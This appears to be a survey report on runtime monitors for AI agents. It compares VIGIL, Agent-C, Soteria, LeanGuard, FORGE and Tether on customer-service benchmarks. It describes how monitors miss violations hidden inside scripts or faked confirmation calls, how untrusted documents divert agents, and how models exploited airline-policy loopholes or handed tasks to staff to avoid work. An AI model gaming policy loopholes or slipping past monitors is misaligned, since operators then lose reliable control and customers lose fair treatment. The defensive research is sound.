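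Checking another rule in the example requires the history of earlier calls. The camera moves with the car, so the agent first estimates the camera's motion, stores the estimate in a file M and uses M to separate moving objects from the background. The rule requires the agent to validate such a file before using it. In the recorded run, each call was acceptable by itself, but the agent used M without validating it and then validated only the final output, which passed.

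VIGIL expresses this as a precedence rule with a variable: a step that uses x must come after a step that validates x. Both steps must refer to the same x, so validating a different file does not count. The language has five other basic forms, which forbid an event outright, require a later response, require the response within a set number of events, check only the final state of something the agent changed several times, or forbid an event between a trigger and the step that resolves it. A solver compares each rule with the recorded facts. If they conflict, it returns a smallest set of conditions that cause the conflict, which identifies the offending call.

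A rule that detects a missing validation works only if the trace is complete, because VIGIL treats any event missing from the trace as one that did not happen. In one run that VIGIL misjudged, the agent ran a script called secure_archive.py, which packed a file into an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. The policy required an integrity check between writing the archive and deleting the file, but the trace showed neither step because both happened inside the script.

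Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with other systems on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a skill's specification and 80 did not.

| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| LLM judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The LLM judge read the whole trace and decided whether the run was acceptable. Progent turns a policy into a list of permitted calls and forbids all others. This caused 47 false alarms, all on harmless calls that the policies did not list.

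Li and colleagues chose and labelled these runs themselves and focused on violations that depend on history. On two public collections of test cases, where most violations show in a single action, the gap between VIGIL and AgentSpec almost disappeared. Their F1 scores, which combine missed violations and false alarms, were 94.2 and 91.9 per cent on one collection and 96.3 and 96.0 per cent on the other. An organisation whose rules are mostly outright bans would therefore gain little from monitoring the whole run.

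Rules about history occur in published skills. One package from the software company Databricks tells the agent to stop immediately if the company's command-line tool is missing or older than version 0.292.0. Other documents in the package give commands for that tool without repeating the condition. In a test run, the agent's version check did not return the required version, but the agent ran commands with the tool anyway. VIGIL identified the first of these commands as the call to block. Nothing was at risk, because Li and colleagues had replaced the tool with a stand-in that only logged commands.

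VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds to process a trace. Checking the rules took 0.27 seconds, and translating the written specification into rules with a language model took nearly all the rest. A deployment could store and reuse the translated rules.

### When a monitor sees only part of the run

The script that VIGIL missed is one example of a more general problem. Ferrando studied this problem in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (October 2026) by giving several monitors different views of the same workflow.

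In this workflow, an agent responds to computer incidents by collecting diagnostic data, saving a checkpoint, applying a repair and sending a report to somebody outside the organisation. The first monitor checks the order of events. It permits a repair only if an approval occurred within the last six steps and a checkpoint was saved within the last three. It also blocks reports labelled as secret, but it doesn't receive their text or destination. The second monitor checks the text and destination of each report, but it doesn't receive the history of earlier events.

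Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. With no monitor, all six unsafe calls ran. Each monitor alone let two through. The first monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report wrongly labelled as public, and the second missed a repair without approval and one whose approval was too old. With both monitors active, none of the six ran, and neither blocked any of the 28 safe calls.

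A second experiment varied the information the monitors received. The agent obtained approval through one piece of software and sent reports through another, and each report needed approval for its own incident. Of the eight requests to send a report, six were unsafe and two were safe. When the first monitor received events from both pieces of software, labelled by incident, the system decided all eight correctly. When it received events only from the reporting software, it received no approvals, so the system blocked both safe reports. When it received events from both but without the incident labels, the system allowed a report about incident B based on an approval for incident A.

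Ferrando gives an exact condition for a sufficient view. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from a trace τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer to the monitor's question, such as whether the agent may send this report. The monitor can always answer correctly only if, for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′).

A monitor can judge traces correctly only if any two that look the same to it have the same correct answer. Without the incident labels, "approve A, report on A" and "approve A, report on B" look identical, although the agent is allowed to do only the first. The monitor must therefore allow both or block both.

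Filtering can also distort a limit that counts steps. If the monitor ignores the diagnostic steps, an approval from seven steps ago may appear only four steps old. An engineer who reduces the monitor's input to save time therefore has to recheck the condition.

In both experiments, scripts rather than a language model chose the calls. The numbers show which information each check needed, but not how often real agents would attempt an unsafe call. Ferrando also ran the workflow with a small language model, but only four times.

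Even a monitor that sees enough prevents harm only under further conditions, which Ferrando states as a theorem. Every effect must pass through a point where the guard can hold it back, and the guard must reject every forbidden call. If the guard rejects a call or fails, the call must not run. The system must also handle calls one at a time. Otherwise, if a shop allows one refund per order and the agent requests two for the same order at once, the guard could check both against a record that shows no refund and let both through.

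### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, with a language model playing the customer. They added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break a rule, for instance by cancelling somebody else's reservation, and repeated the experiments three times. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised average conformance from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5, both closed models released in 2025.

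Without a guard, GPT-5 and Sonnet each conformed in about 86 per cent of runs on the 165 ordinary tasks. GPT-5's average is higher because of the tasks with hostile customers, where it conformed in 75 per cent of runs and Sonnet in 35 per cent. The table shows the two kinds of task separately, with task success measured only on the ordinary ones.

| Model | Shop: conformance | Shop: success | Airline: conformance | Airline: success | Hostile customers: conformance |
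| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 35% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% | 100% |

The paper's summary reports that overall task success rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Sonnet and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Weighting its detailed results by the number of tasks gives lower rates, which rise from 66.1 to 69.3 per cent for Sonnet and from 61.0 to 64.3 per cent for GPT-5. Either way, the gain is between three and five percentage points.

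A run counts as a success here only if the agent completes the task and follows the rules. A guard can therefore raise the success rate by pushing the agent from a forbidden route onto a permitted one, as it did with the kettles. On the airline tasks this seldom worked for Sonnet. Sonnet broke a rule in 15 of the 50 tasks without a guard and in none with Agent-C, but it completed less than one more task on average with Agent-C. In most of the tasks where it had broken a rule, it seems to have followed the rules but failed to complete the task.

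Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with other guards only on the three open Qwen3 models. One of these guards was DynaGuard, a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each call. The results below are for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on ordinary tasks.

| Guard | Shop: conformance | Shop: success | Airline: conformance | Airline: success | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
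| none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 s |

DynaGuard made the agent follow the rules more often but cut its success on the shop tasks by more than half. In the kettle exchange, which Kamath and colleagues ran with the smaller Qwen3-8B, DynaGuard rejected many calls but still let the agent read the order before identifying the customer. AgentSpec did much better, and the agent succeeded at slightly more airline tasks with it than with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so someone with more experience of AgentSpec might have got better results.

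The average task took 44 per cent longer with Agent-C than with no guard, and 17 per cent longer than with AgentSpec. The slowdown was proportionally larger for smaller models. With Qwen3-14B, a shop task took 272 seconds with Agent-C and 130 without. The published timings do not cover the closed models, where Agent-C must resend the whole prompt after each rejected call.

### What does 100 per cent conformance mean?

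The 100 per cent score means that no tool call in any run broke the rules as Kamath and colleagues had formalised them. Agent-C is designed to block every call that would break them, so a score of 99 per cent would have indicated a bug in Agent-C and revealed nothing about the language model. The score is therefore evidence that the program does what the proof claims. The scores without a guard are more informative about the models.

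Sonnet with Agent-C conformed in every airline task but failed more than half of them, so a perfect conformance score does not mean that the agent did its job. The score also does not measure whether the formal rules match the shop's written policy, since an error in translating the policy into rules would affect the guard without lowering the score.

Some of the formal rules also check less than their wording suggests. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes an order. Confirmation happens in conversation, where Agent-C cannot check it, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool called action_confirmed, which only records that the customer has agreed. The formal rule requires a call to this tool, with the right action and order number, before the change. But the agent makes that call itself, so the run still conforms if the agent calls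 action_confirmed without asking the customer. Ferrando warns that a model's claim that somebody has approved an action does not show that they have. In Ferrando's workflow, a separate program validates the approval.

The rule about reading orders has a similar gap. It requires a lookup that returned the owner's ID, and anybody who knows Ethan Thomas's email address can give it to the agent for that lookup. Agent-C would then let the agent read his order to a stranger. The shop's policy accepts an email address as identification, so the agent would have followed both the written rule and the formal one. The rule relies on a weak environment assumption, that the customer is really the owner.

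These rules check only tool calls, so they don't apply to what the agent tells the customer. The agent could read an order with permission and then give the wrong delivery date. It could promise a refund that it never requests, or wrongly tell a customer that the policy forbids a valid claim. A guard on tool calls can stop the airline's agent from issuing a certificate that the customer never asked for, but the agent may already have offered it.

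## What can the agent do after a call is blocked?

A guard that blocks a call prevents a violation but may leave the customer's request half finished. Suppose an airline customer asks the agent to add two checked bags to a trip and then move the trip to a later date. The agent adds the bags and charges for them, but the guard blocks the flight change because the customer has a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow customers to change. The airline doesn't let customers remove bags either, so the customer has paid for bags on a flight they no longer want. The agent should have checked the fare before charging for the bags.

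*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model writes a plan for the customer's request, and a separate program checks the plan against the rules before the agent makes any call. A monitor then checks each call during the run. Soteria makes and checks a new plan each time the customer writes, whereas Agentproof checks an agent's workflow only once, before deployment.

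### What the verifier checks

A Soteria plan is a graph. Its nodes, called states, are the stages of a procedure, and its edges, called transitions, lead from one stage to the next. Each transition can make at most one tool call. It may also have a condition on the information collected so far, which must be true for the agent to take the transition. (He et al. call this condition a guard, but this report uses "guard" for the program that blocks calls.) A plan ends either in an accepting state, where the agent has completed the task, or in a halting state, where it cannot safely continue.

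Each tool has a precondition, which its inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which its outputs should meet. A payment tool might require a positive amount and return a confirmation number. For each state s, Soteria combines the postconditions of earlier calls with the conditions on earlier transitions. The resulting formula, Σ(s), describes all the values the plan's variables could have when the agent reaches s. Dafny, an existing program verifier, then checks four things.

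- **Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v)**, for every call with arguments v that the plan makes from s under condition g. Whenever the agent could make the call, the arguments meet the tool's precondition P.
- **Σ(s) is satisfiable**, for every state before the end. Some values of the variables lead to this state, so the plan contains no branch that can never run.
- **Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ**, where g₁ to gₙ are the conditions on the transitions out of s. At least one of them is always true, so the agent cannot get stuck.
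- **φ holds at every final state**, for every policy rule φ and every path. The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path, with their order, arguments and results, and tests the rule against this log.

Soteria also rejects plans with loops, so every path through a verified plan comes to an end.

### The cancellation plan

In He and colleagues' main example, a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The example uses two simplified rules. The agent must check that the passenger has flown no part of the booking, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of the booking. The first plan has four working states:

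1. LOOKUP: read the reservation, then go to CHECK_AGE.
2. CHECK_AGE: calculate the hours since booking, then go to CHECK_RULES.
3. CHECK_RULES: go to DO_CANCEL if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise to NOT_PERMITTED, a halting state.
4. DO_CANCEL: cancel the reservation, then go to DONE, an accepting state.

The agent cannot get stuck at CHECK_RULES, because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. But the plan breaks the first rule, which reads

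∀c ∈ Cancel ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown ( c′ ≺ c ∧ rid(c′) = rid(c) ∧ result(c′) = true )

Every cancellation must come after a call to the tool No-Flown, for the same reservation, that returned "true". The path to DONE contains a cancellation but no call to No-Flown, so Dafny reports an error. Soteria then rejects the plan and sends the model the rule that failed. In the main experiments, the model could retry eight times.

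The repair adds a state, CHECK_FLOWN, that calls No-Flown after LOOKUP. No-Flown can return "false", so the plan must continue towards the cancellation only if the result is "true", and otherwise go to NOT_PERMITTED. If the customer made the booking 26 hours ago and hasn't flown yet, the repaired plan runs as follows.

| State | Tool call | Result | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOOKUP | read RES123 | booking details | CHECK_FLOWN |
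| CHECK_FLOWN | No-Flown | true | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | hours since booking | 26 | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | 26 > 24 | NOT_PERMITTED |

The agent refuses, and the booking stays as it was. A refusal might be wrong, because the airline's full policy gives four grounds for cancelling, and a booking made within the last 24 hours is only one of them. He et al. print a longer version of the plan that includes business class and insurance but leaves out flights cancelled by the airline. Their 24 rules for the airline would not expose this omission, because none of them requires the agent to cancel. A plan can therefore satisfy every rule and still refuse a customer who is entitled to a cancellation.

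The passenger with the bags could have a similar problem, because a plan that charges for the bags, then checks the fare and halts would break none of the 24 rules, and halting counts as a proper end. Planning gives the model a chance to put the fare check first, but the verification doesn't require this order.

### Following the plan

The model may depart from a verified plan while executing it, and some plans never pass verification. Soteria therefore also has a monitor that checks each proposed call, much as Agent-C does. The monitor only compares recorded values, so it needs no solver during the run.

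Soteria also gives the model the plan as a flowchart and removes branches as results come in. For the 26-hour-old booking, the cancellation branch disappears once the agent knows the booking's age. If the booking is instead 12 hours old and the model tries to cancel without calling No-Flown, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing check, which is also the next step on the flowchart. The model can then call No-Flown and cancel. If the flowchart has no next step, the model has to work out what to do from the reason for the block.

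The model can also make calls outside the plan if they break no rule. For example, if the customer asks about a second reservation, the model can look it up. In a stricter mode meant for high-stakes work, Soteria allows only the calls the plan lists at that point, so it would block this harmless lookup.

A plan can also help with rules that require a later action, which a monitor cannot force an agent to take. For example, one rule requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. The verifier accepts a plan only if every path that writes a file also reads it back, and the monitor checks again at the end of the task.

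### Did planning improve the results?

He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 shop tasks from *τ²-Bench*, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with no guard, AgentSpec, NeMo Guardrails (in which a language model judges each call) and Agent Behavioral Contracts (which checks conditions on calls and on the agent's state). With Soteria, every run conformed to the formal rules, while no other method exceeded 93 per cent conformance on any benchmark with any model. The comparison did not include Agent-C, which also reached 100 per cent in its own tests.

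The table gives success rates, counting only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a formal rule. "Best other" is the highest rate among the four alternatives for that model and benchmark.

| Model | Airline: best other | Airline: Soteria | Shop: best other | Shop: Soteria | Toolathlon: best other | Toolathlon: Soteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
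| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. He and colleagues conclude that agents can be made safer without becoming less useful, but their Toolathlon results don't fully support this. Without a guard, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, including 8 in which it broke a rule. With Soteria, it completed 8, all without breaking a rule. Haiku's completed tasks fell from 7 to 4. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the broken rules matter. Some were minor, such as writing a file without first listing the folder.

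The definition of a violation also affects the comparison. If an agent reads the flight dates, correctly concludes that the passenger hasn't flown and cancels without calling No-Flown, it still breaks the formal rule. For insured passengers, the formal cancellation rule is looser than the written policy because it lets them cancel for any reason. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

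The largest gain, for Opus in the shop, was partly due to a low starting score. Without a guard, Opus completed 53.5 per cent of the shop tasks, including those in which it broke a rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports 91.9 per cent for the same model on *τ²-Bench*'s shop tasks. Anthropic used maximum reasoning effort, whereas He and colleagues used low effort. The two tests may differ in other ways, but more reasoning might have produced much of the gain without a plan.

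Without Soteria, Opus at low effort often gave up. In one task, it collected everything it needed for an exchange in 11 calls, then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in 57 per cent of the shop tasks that required one, compared with 100 per cent with Soteria. It had no guard to block its calls, so this part of the gain came from a plan that specified which change to make, not from recovery after a block.

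He and colleagues also added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks. One part is a library of pre-verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. A larger plan can use a sub-plan as if it were a single tool.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
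| no plan or monitor | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| plus verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| plus sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| plus monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone added one successful task for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini. The monitor made the largest difference, but He and colleagues did not test it without a plan, so the table doesn't show how much the plan helps after a block. AgentSpec, which monitors without a plan, reached 50 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini and 36 per cent with Gemini. These figures come from single runs. Over five airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini, with the planner limited to three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

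If a plan still fails verification after the last retry, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the model about the rules it could not establish. He et al. report how often this happened only for GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, where 65 of 68 plans passed verification, 33 of them at the first attempt, and three were only partly verified. Without sub-plans, 38 of 60 passed. GPT-5.4-mini still failed 20 of the 50 airline tasks in the main test, so most of those failures probably happened under fully verified plans.

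Planning also costs money, particularly in conversations. Compared with using no guard, Soteria raised the cost of an airline task from 32 cents to 80 with Opus and from 3 cents to 12.5 with GPT-5.4-mini. The median planning time was between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and Soteria was cheaper than no guard for all four models, with the cost per task falling from 97 cents to 43 for Opus.

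### Trying again, repairing the call or asking

For an agent without a plan, the simplest response to a block is to try another call, as Agent-C does when it resamples. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how often agents recover this way. Their guard uses Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on the airline, shop and telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench*. One version of the guard reported only that a call had not run, while another also named the broken rule and hinted at what to do next, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

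| | No guard | Block only | Block with reason and hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | – | 620 | 526 |
| Actions later carried out properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents that received a reason repeated themselves less and recovered more often, but they still recovered fewer than one in ten blocked actions. Many of these actions were correctly blocked because the resource belonged to someone else or the policy prohibited the action. In telecom, agents often tried to call tools that only the customer could use. Blocking actions without reasons or hints lowered task success by 3.8 points. Adding reasons and hints reduced the loss to 1.8 points, but that loss could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two versions of the guard.

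A program can also look for a permitted call similar to the one it blocked. Sankar and colleagues tested this on recorded runs, using only blocks caused by the values in a call. For 88 of 252 such blocks, their program found a changed call and proved that the policy allowed it, in a median of two milliseconds. For instance, when an agent tried to request payment of a telecom bill that wasn't yet due, the program substituted the customer's overdue bill. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call itself, and in 16 of those it completed the task. It completed the task in only 7 of the other 66 cases. The agents never received these repairs, so the figures don't show whether the repairs would have helped.

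A permitted repair may not be what the customer wants. In 64 of the 88 repairs, the program redirected a refund to the original payment method. A customer who asked for the money to be sent somewhere else may prefer to keep the goods than accept that refund, so the agent should ask before making the repaired call.

Asking the customer works when the customer can supply what is missing, such as a confirmation or an order number. LeanGuard's design ties each confirmation to one exact action and lets the agent use it only once, so a yes to one exchange cannot authorise another. But customers can't waive the airline's rules, so any exception has to come from someone at the airline with the authority to grant it.

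An agent can also hand a case to staff to avoid work, as Opus did in the shop. Soteria's rules limit this by requiring the agent to look up a reservation before it transfers a passenger it has identified. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which tests another check on agents' decisions, reports that agents fail *τ²-Bench*'s telecom tasks mainly by giving up too early.

### When the right answer is no

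Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, allowing the agents to read data but not change it. The success rate of attacks made directly in the user's instructions fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. The agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because many of those tasks required changing data.

Refusal is still the correct outcome in many customer-service tasks, but benchmarks that compare databases may give a reasoned refusal the same score as doing nothing, because neither changes the database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks in the original *τ-bench*. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a slightly lower shop figure, 5 of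 115 tasks. He and colleagues compared Soteria with other guarded and unguarded agents, several of which succeeded on less than 38 per cent of the airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*, although that version can also test what the agent tells the customer.

Other benchmarks score refusals separately. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) distinguishes correct refusals from unnecessary ones by checking the policy and the agent's permissions, and uses an LLM judge when those checks are inconclusive. *AgentBoundary* (2026) counts over-refusal only on harmless tasks that the user has authorised, and only if the agent failed the task and stopped, refused or avoided a necessary step while a safe action was still available. By this definition, an agent that stops because every remaining action would break a rule has not over-refused.

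Sometimes it is unclear whether the policy requires a refusal. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes a *τ²-Bench* task in which a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to change flights, and the agent is expected to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the cabin, which the policy allows on every ticket, and then changing the flight under the new cabin's rules.

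He and colleagues describe a similar manoeuvre, in which GPT-5.4-mini, running without a guard, upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave it full credit because the final database matched the expected one. They call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of their 24 formal rules forbids it. Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had not checked whether the flights had already been flown, but would have allowed it if the agent had made that check and looked up the upgraded booking. Anthropic left the airline tasks out of its results for Opus 4.6 because the benchmark's policy still had loopholes of this kind.

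## What if a rule depends on where the data came from?

Suppose a company's assistant wants to email a supplier. The company has no objection if the text comes from the public price list, but it objects if the text draws on a confidential file and the assistant has also read an outside document, since that document may contain instructions meant to steer the assistant. An action's provenance is the record of which earlier events and data influenced it.

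The order of events is not enough to apply this rule. Suppose the company's log shows four tool calls: read the supplier's document, read the confidential file, read the price list, email the supplier. If one agent made all four, the email could contain anything from the file. But suppose one agent made the first two calls while preparing an internal memo, and another agent, which never exchanged a message with the first, read only the price list and wrote the email. Then nothing confidential can have reached the supplier, although the log lists the same calls in the same order. Schneider's automaton that forbids any message after a file read would stop the email in both cases.

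### A graph of possible influence

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records provenance as the agents work. The monitor was called PCAS when the paper first circulated in February 2026 and is now called FORGE.

FORGE treats each message, tool call and tool result as an event, and draws an edge from one event to another if the first helped produce the second. A message written by a model gets an edge from every message in the history the model received, and a tool's result gets an edge from the call that requested it. An event u "happens before" an event v if a path of edges leads from u to v. The idea comes from Leslie Lamport's 1978 work on networks of computers. This order is only partial, so in the case of the two agents, neither the email nor the reading of the confidential file happens before the other, regardless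 of their clock times. To judge an action, FORGE looks at its "backward slice", the events that happen before it.

FORGE cannot determine which parts of its history a model used, so an edge means only that one event may have influenced another. An extra edge can cause an unnecessary block, but a missing edge can hide an influence the rule covers.

Operators write their policies in Datalog, a language of if-then rules (how faithfully such rules express a written policy is a separate problem). The ban on the supplier email comes down to five rules, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

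```
1  Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
2  Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
3  HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
4  HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
5  Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

"Tainted" and "HasSecret" are information-flow labels, which travel with data from event to event. Palumbo and colleagues' main example is a run of seven events, v0 to v6. Event v3 is a document from an outside vendor, v5 is the content of a sensitive file, and v6 is an email that the agent is trying to send outside the organisation. The other four events start without labels. FORGE reaches its verdict as follows.

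- The vendor's document is untrusted input, so rule 1 gives Tainted(v3).
- A path of edges leads from v3 to v6. Rule 2 passes the label along each edge in turn, which gives Tainted(v6).
- The file is sensitive input, so rule 3 gives HasSecret(v5).
- The email depends on v5, so rule 4 gives HasSecret(v6).
- The email is an external send with both labels, so rule 5 gives Deny(v6), and FORGE blocks it.

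The email would have gone out if the agent had never opened the file, because FORGE could not have derived HasSecret(v6). It would also have gone out if the agent had read the file but nothing untrusted. These rules therefore don't block all sharing of secrets. For instance, a user can send a sensitive file to an outside lawyer, as long as no untrusted text could have prompted the email.

Rules 2 and 4 are recursive, meaning each uses the label it defines. Without recursion, someone would have to write a separate rule for each number of intermediate events, and the rules would miss any run with more steps than the longest rule covers. Datalog applies the rules until they yield no new facts. A finite graph allows only finitely many facts, so this always ends, which matters because the agent is waiting for an answer.

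A policy can also contain rules that derive Allow. FORGE resolves conflicts by "deny-overrides", which means one Deny blocks the action, however many rules allow it. If the rules derive only Allow, the action goes ahead, and if they derive neither, a default applies. So a sales department that adds a rule allowing emails to suppliers cannot accidentally cancel the ban.

The graph can also show whether a required step happened at the right point. In another example, a coding assistant must not publish its changes until every edit has passed a security scan. A scan covers an edit only if the edit is in the scan's backward slice, so a scan run before an edit doesn't cover it.

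### Results with several agents and with customers

Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule involving more than one agent on MALADE, a system in which five agents work out whether a type of drug affects a health outcome. One agent queries a US Food and Drug Administration database of drug labels. It starts a new session each time another agent gives it a task, and the rule requires it to get approval in that session before querying the database. An approval from an earlier session doesn't count, even though it appears before the query in the log.

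In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 queries without approval and broke the rule in every run. In 15 runs with FORGE, the monitor blocked all 40 unapproved queries, and the agents then obtained approval. All answers were correct in both conditions. The average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 seconds without it. Approval was easy to get, since the instructions in FORGE's error message were to keep calling the approval tool until it returned an approval. The test therefore shows that FORGE can tie an approval to the right session, but not that anyone considered the request before it was approved.

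Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview four times on each airline and shop task in *τ²-Bench*. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for the shop. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved most (63.0 to 77.5 per cent), while Gemini's success rate fell slightly (82.5 to 81.0 per cent). FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those. The check added little delay, with a median wait of 0.72 milliseconds for a verdict when 32 agents were running at once.

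The published rules for these tasks mostly concern what the customer said and what the records show, so the results provide little evidence about provenance in particular. The rules also have gaps. The airline's agent needs the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. FORGE accepts any confirmation from earlier in the conversation, for any reservation, whereas LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one action. Both written policies also forbid more than one tool call at a time, but no formal rule enforces this. Under FORGE, the agents made several calls at once in 34 per cent of the airline turns in which they used tools.

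### The price of caution

A model receives its whole history each time it writes, so a cautious monitor has to treat everything in that history as an influence on the result. Once an agent has read one email from a stranger, all its later actions count as tainted. A policy that forbids every consequential action in that state is safe but blocks much ordinary work. For example, an assistant that has read a customer's email could no longer book a meeting its user asked for.

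Palumbo and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain text meant to divert the agent. They used FORGE to enforce two policies. One came from FIDES, an earlier system, and labels the agent's context as a whole, forbidding consequential calls once it contains untrusted content. The other checks where each argument in a call came from. If the user named the recipient and asked for an email, the agent may send it even after reading something untrusted.

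The agent was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the absolute rates may not hold for current models. In all four set-ups below, the benchmark repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no diversion attempted | Tasks completed, diversion attempted | Successful diversions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
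| list of permitted tools, chosen by a model for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance of each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two FORGE policies offered almost the same protection, but the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks when the policy examined each argument. It still completed a quarter fewer harmless tasks under that policy than with no monitor. The policy refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 harmless runs, and the agent still finished the task in only 36 of those 151. The list of permitted tools let through about three times as many diversions, but it reduced the number of harmless tasks completed by only half as much. Which is better depends on how much damage a successful diversion could do.

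Knowing where an argument came from isn't always enough to check it. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the largest file in a folder without naming it. The agent has to get the file's identifier from the folder listing that the tool returned, but the identifiers of all the other files come from the same listing. The policy therefore takes "largest" from the user's request, works out from the listing which file that is, and requires the call to name it. If the agent deletes that file and lists the folder again, another file is now the largest, and this rule would allow the agent to delete it too. The policy therefore needs a second rule that refuses the call if any listing so far points to a different file.

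### Commands that do not reveal their effects

FORGE can label the result of a call to read_file because the call includes the file's name. An agent working at the command line can instead run a script, and the command doesn't have to include the names of the files the script opens. The monitor could run the script to find out what it does, but by then the script may have changed files or sent data elsewhere.

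Tether, the system by Sistla and colleagues that runs commands in a disposable layer, avoids this in four steps.

1. **Run.** The command runs on top of the real file system, but its changes go into the disposable layer. A local proxy holds every request to the network.
2. **Infer.** Tether records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open, read or write something. It translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload.
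3. **Judge and update.** A monitor checks each abstract action against the policy and updates the labels of the files involved.
4. **Commit or discard.** If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it throws the layer away.

Tether has to treat network requests separately because a program may be unable to continue without a reply, as Ligatti and colleagues observed of emails. It therefore holds each request, then forwards or drops it based on what the command has done so far. If the command later breaks a rule, Tether can discard the command's file changes but cannot recall a request it has already forwarded.

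Tether's labels have levels. Sistla and colleagues use Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret for confidentiality, with a separate scale for trustworthiness. Let σ(f) be the label of file f, T the label of everything the agent has read into its context, and x ⊔ y the more restrictive of two labels on one scale. Leaving aside labels on folders, the main updates are

read(f): T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)

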